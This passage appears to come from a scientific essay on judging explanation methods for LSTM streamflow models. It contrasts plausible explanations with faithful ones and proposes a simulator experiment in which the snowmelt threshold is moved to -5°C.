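Agreement with hydrology makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. If a network uses potential evapotranspiration to predict snowmelt, a faithful heatmap should highlight it. A hydrologist might reject that heatmap and prefer one that highlights temperature, even though the second heatmap misrepresents the network. Judging methods by outside knowledge therefore favours those that make networks look sensible.

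Lees and colleagues trained their network without soil moisture data, yet one set of weights recovered soil moisture across hundreds of basins. Such agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could have a common cause, because the weather determines both the cell states and the soil moisture.

The strength of this reply also depends on the network's inputs. *Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between cell states and groundwater flow in New Mexico. This agreement is less surprising than in the British study, because the network's inputs included the amount of water stored as snow and there were 256 units in which to find a match.

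Simulated rivers could help test whether an explanation is faithful to the network or only plausible. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) trains an LSTM on soil-water data from a physical simulator, so the processes behind the data are known. A further experiment could change the simulator so that snow melts at −5°C instead of 0°C, then train a new LSTM on the resulting flow. If the network predicts this flow accurately in varied weather, a faithful method should reveal the −5°C melting point. An explanation that still showed melting at 0°C would be plausible but unfaithful.
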